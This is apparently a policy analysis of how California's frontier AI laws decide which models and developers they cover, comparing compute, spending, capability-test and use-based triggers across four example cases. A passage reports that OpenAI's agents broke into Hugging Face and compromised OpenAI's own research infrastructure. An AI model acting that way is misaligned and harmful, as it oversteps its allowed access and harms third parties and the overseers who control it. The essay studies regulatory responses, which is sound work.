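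Newsom's experts found capability tests promising because they measure what a safety law is meant to address. The experts hoped that government testing institutes in the US and Britain, and companies' safety frameworks, would help people agree on which tests to use.

Even with good tests, lawmakers would need a first filter to decide who must take them, because requiring tests of every model would burden students and small companies. The invented example of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, can show how the filter and the tests might work together. Here, covering a dangerous model adds 3 a year and burdening a harmless one subtracts 1. The original threshold is worth 12. The lower threshold covers 8 dangerous models and 22 harmless ones, so it is worth only 2 if all 30 developers have the full duties.

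Suppose instead that all 30 models take a test costing 0.1 each, and only the developers of those that fail have the full duties. If the test correctly identifies 7 of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 2 of the harmless ones, the law is worth:

7 × 3 − 2 × 1 − 30 × 0.1 = 16

This is better than the original threshold. But if the test identified only 5 of the 8 dangerous models, the result would fall to 10, and the original threshold would be better. A low first threshold is therefore a good idea only if the later tests are cheap and fairly accurate.

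Capability tests can exempt a large model that is harmless, but they can't exempt a dangerous model's harmless uses. A model that could help someone build a weapon would fail the test even if nearly all of its customers were retailers.

### Rules attached to the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, had warned against use-based rules in California.

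This approach suits a company like Anthropic because the law would still apply if the company split its spending among many smaller training runs. A company-wide rule could also cover research and testing that never lead to a product.

Michigan's House Bill 4668 has a trigger of this kind. According to Reason Foundation, it covers any entity that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so a large developer's model could meet the $5 million test with a small fraction of the compute in SB 1047's threshold.

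*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against general company measures such as headcount, partly because leading AI companies can have few employees. A threshold based on AI spending would avoid some of this problem, but it would still exempt a small laboratory with a dangerous model, and outsiders would find the spending hard to check. For example, DeepSeek's published cost for V3 does not show how much the company spent on everything else.

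Company-wide coverage could also extend to trivial products. If a large developer had the same duties for every model, a small spell-checker from Anthropic would receive more scrutiny than a nonprofit's DNA model. The law would have to let the company, or an auditor, concentrate on its riskier models, which again requires a way to identify them.

### Duties that begin during training

SB 53 applies only partly to models that a company has not yet released. Large developers must review their risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, as Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires them to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law does not include the safety procedures that SB 1047 would have required before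 training.

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, including ones that hurt nobody. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

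That definition fits the Hugging Face incident closely, but it may be too narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. An agent that broke into only its developer's systems would not meet the definition, because the developer is not a third party. Nor would a model that helped someone design a pathogen without hacking anything.

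OpenAI's request would change when the duties begin, but not which developers have them. A model that stayed below 10^26 operations would be exempt during training as well as afterward. The threshold is harder to apply during training because the final total isn't yet known, only planned. A developer might extend reinforcement learning after seeing good results and exceed a threshold it had expected to stay under.

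In its later document, OpenAI takes a broader approach to cybersecurity, asking governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control. A developer would protect its training systems, for example, and a hospital its patient records. By contrast, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. OpenAI's proposal resembles Timothy B. Lee's argument that duties should go to whoever has the relevant information and control, though OpenAI applies it only to security.

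### Four cases

Four cases show how the triggers differ. The first is a general-purpose model that a leading lab trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The second is a nonprofit's biology model, similar to Evo 2, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The third is a startup's small model that summarizes medical records for clinics. In the fourth, a retailer answers customers' questions with the largest model on the market, which a company with billions in revenue trained with more than 10^26 operations. For comparison, the table also includes a trigger based on the type of use.

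| Trigger | Leading lab's model below 10^26 | Small biology model | Small medical-records model | Largest model answering customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^26 operations plus revenue (SB 53, amended RAISE Act) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^25 operations or other criteria (EU model rules) | Covered by default | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered unless the developer shows it poses no systemic risk |
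| Tests for catastrophic abilities | Covered if it fails | Covered if it fails a test of biological design | Not covered | Covered if it fails |
| Company's spending on AI | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 extended to training, as OpenAI proposed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered from training onward |
| Use in critical decisions or with sensitive data | Depends on the customer | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered |

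The failure to cover the leading lab's model is the easiest gap to close, and it was also the more serious one in SB 1047. A lower threshold, the EU's criteria, capability tests or a company-wide rule could each close it. California could therefore improve its law a good deal without a trigger that works for every kind of AI.

The biology model is harder to cover. A separate compute threshold for biological data, like the White House's figure of 10^23 operations, would include it, but also many harmless research models. Universities and nonprofits train some of these, so the first requirement would have to be inexpensive, such as a short screening test. Only models that failed would need expensive safeguards.

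None of the six designs covers the medical-records model. This isn't really a fault in a law about catastrophes, since the model's likely harms are leaked records and mistaken summaries. Newsom's experts list health among the areas where the type of use matters, along with jobs, education, housing and criminal justice. They also warn that developers may not know how others use their models, especially when the weights are public. A rule for the medical-records model would work better if it applied to the clinic as well as the startup, and it would not need a compute threshold.

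The retailer's chatbot is the hardest test of the basic-functions complaint. Capability tests would exempt the underlying model only if it were harmless no matter who used it. A trigger based on use would exempt the chatbot, but exempting the developer too would be unsafe because it sells the same model to others. The better solution is to impose no duties on the retailer and keep the developer's duties from growing with each harmless use. SB 1047 already did most of this, and SB 53 does it with fewer duties.

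### Which systems California's next rules might cover

The Carnegie Endowment returned to SB 53 in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. It lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by having companies disclose how they manage risks and letting public bodies check their claims. When a trigger misses a model, the state therefore loses information as well as protection. If officials never receive reports about models below 10^26 operations, they will have trouble telling whether that threshold is too high.

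Newsom's order of 18 September 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), instructed state agencies but imposed no duties on developers. It asked for recommendations on placing independent auditors inside the labs of "large frontier developers", verifying the safety documents of "frontier AI companies", requiring a kill switch for "frontier models", and widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases of loss of control. The order does not define these terms. If they mean the same as in SB 53, the changes would strengthen the rules for the largest models and leave smaller ones exempt.

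The order also sped up two new laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry for people who audit AI (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Neither law requires developers to be audited, so neither needs a size threshold. An audit under SB 813 can count as evidence in a later lawsuit over harm from the developer's AI, which gives developers some reason to volunteer, though the most careless may still decline.

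In more broadly worded recommendations that followed on 18 November, the Governor of California said the state should set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Read literally, these standards would cover the startup with the medical-records model and the nonprofit with the biology model, if each counted as an AI company. This would answer the small-model complaint but also regulate the small developers that SB 1047 spared. If the standards were stricter for more dangerous models, regulators would still need a test or a proxy to identify those models.

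The recommendations also include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials could use it against a particular dangerous system without first defining a class of models, and it would put little burden on harmless uses until they invoked it. But they would have to recognize the danger in time, and they could not recall a model whose weights were already public.
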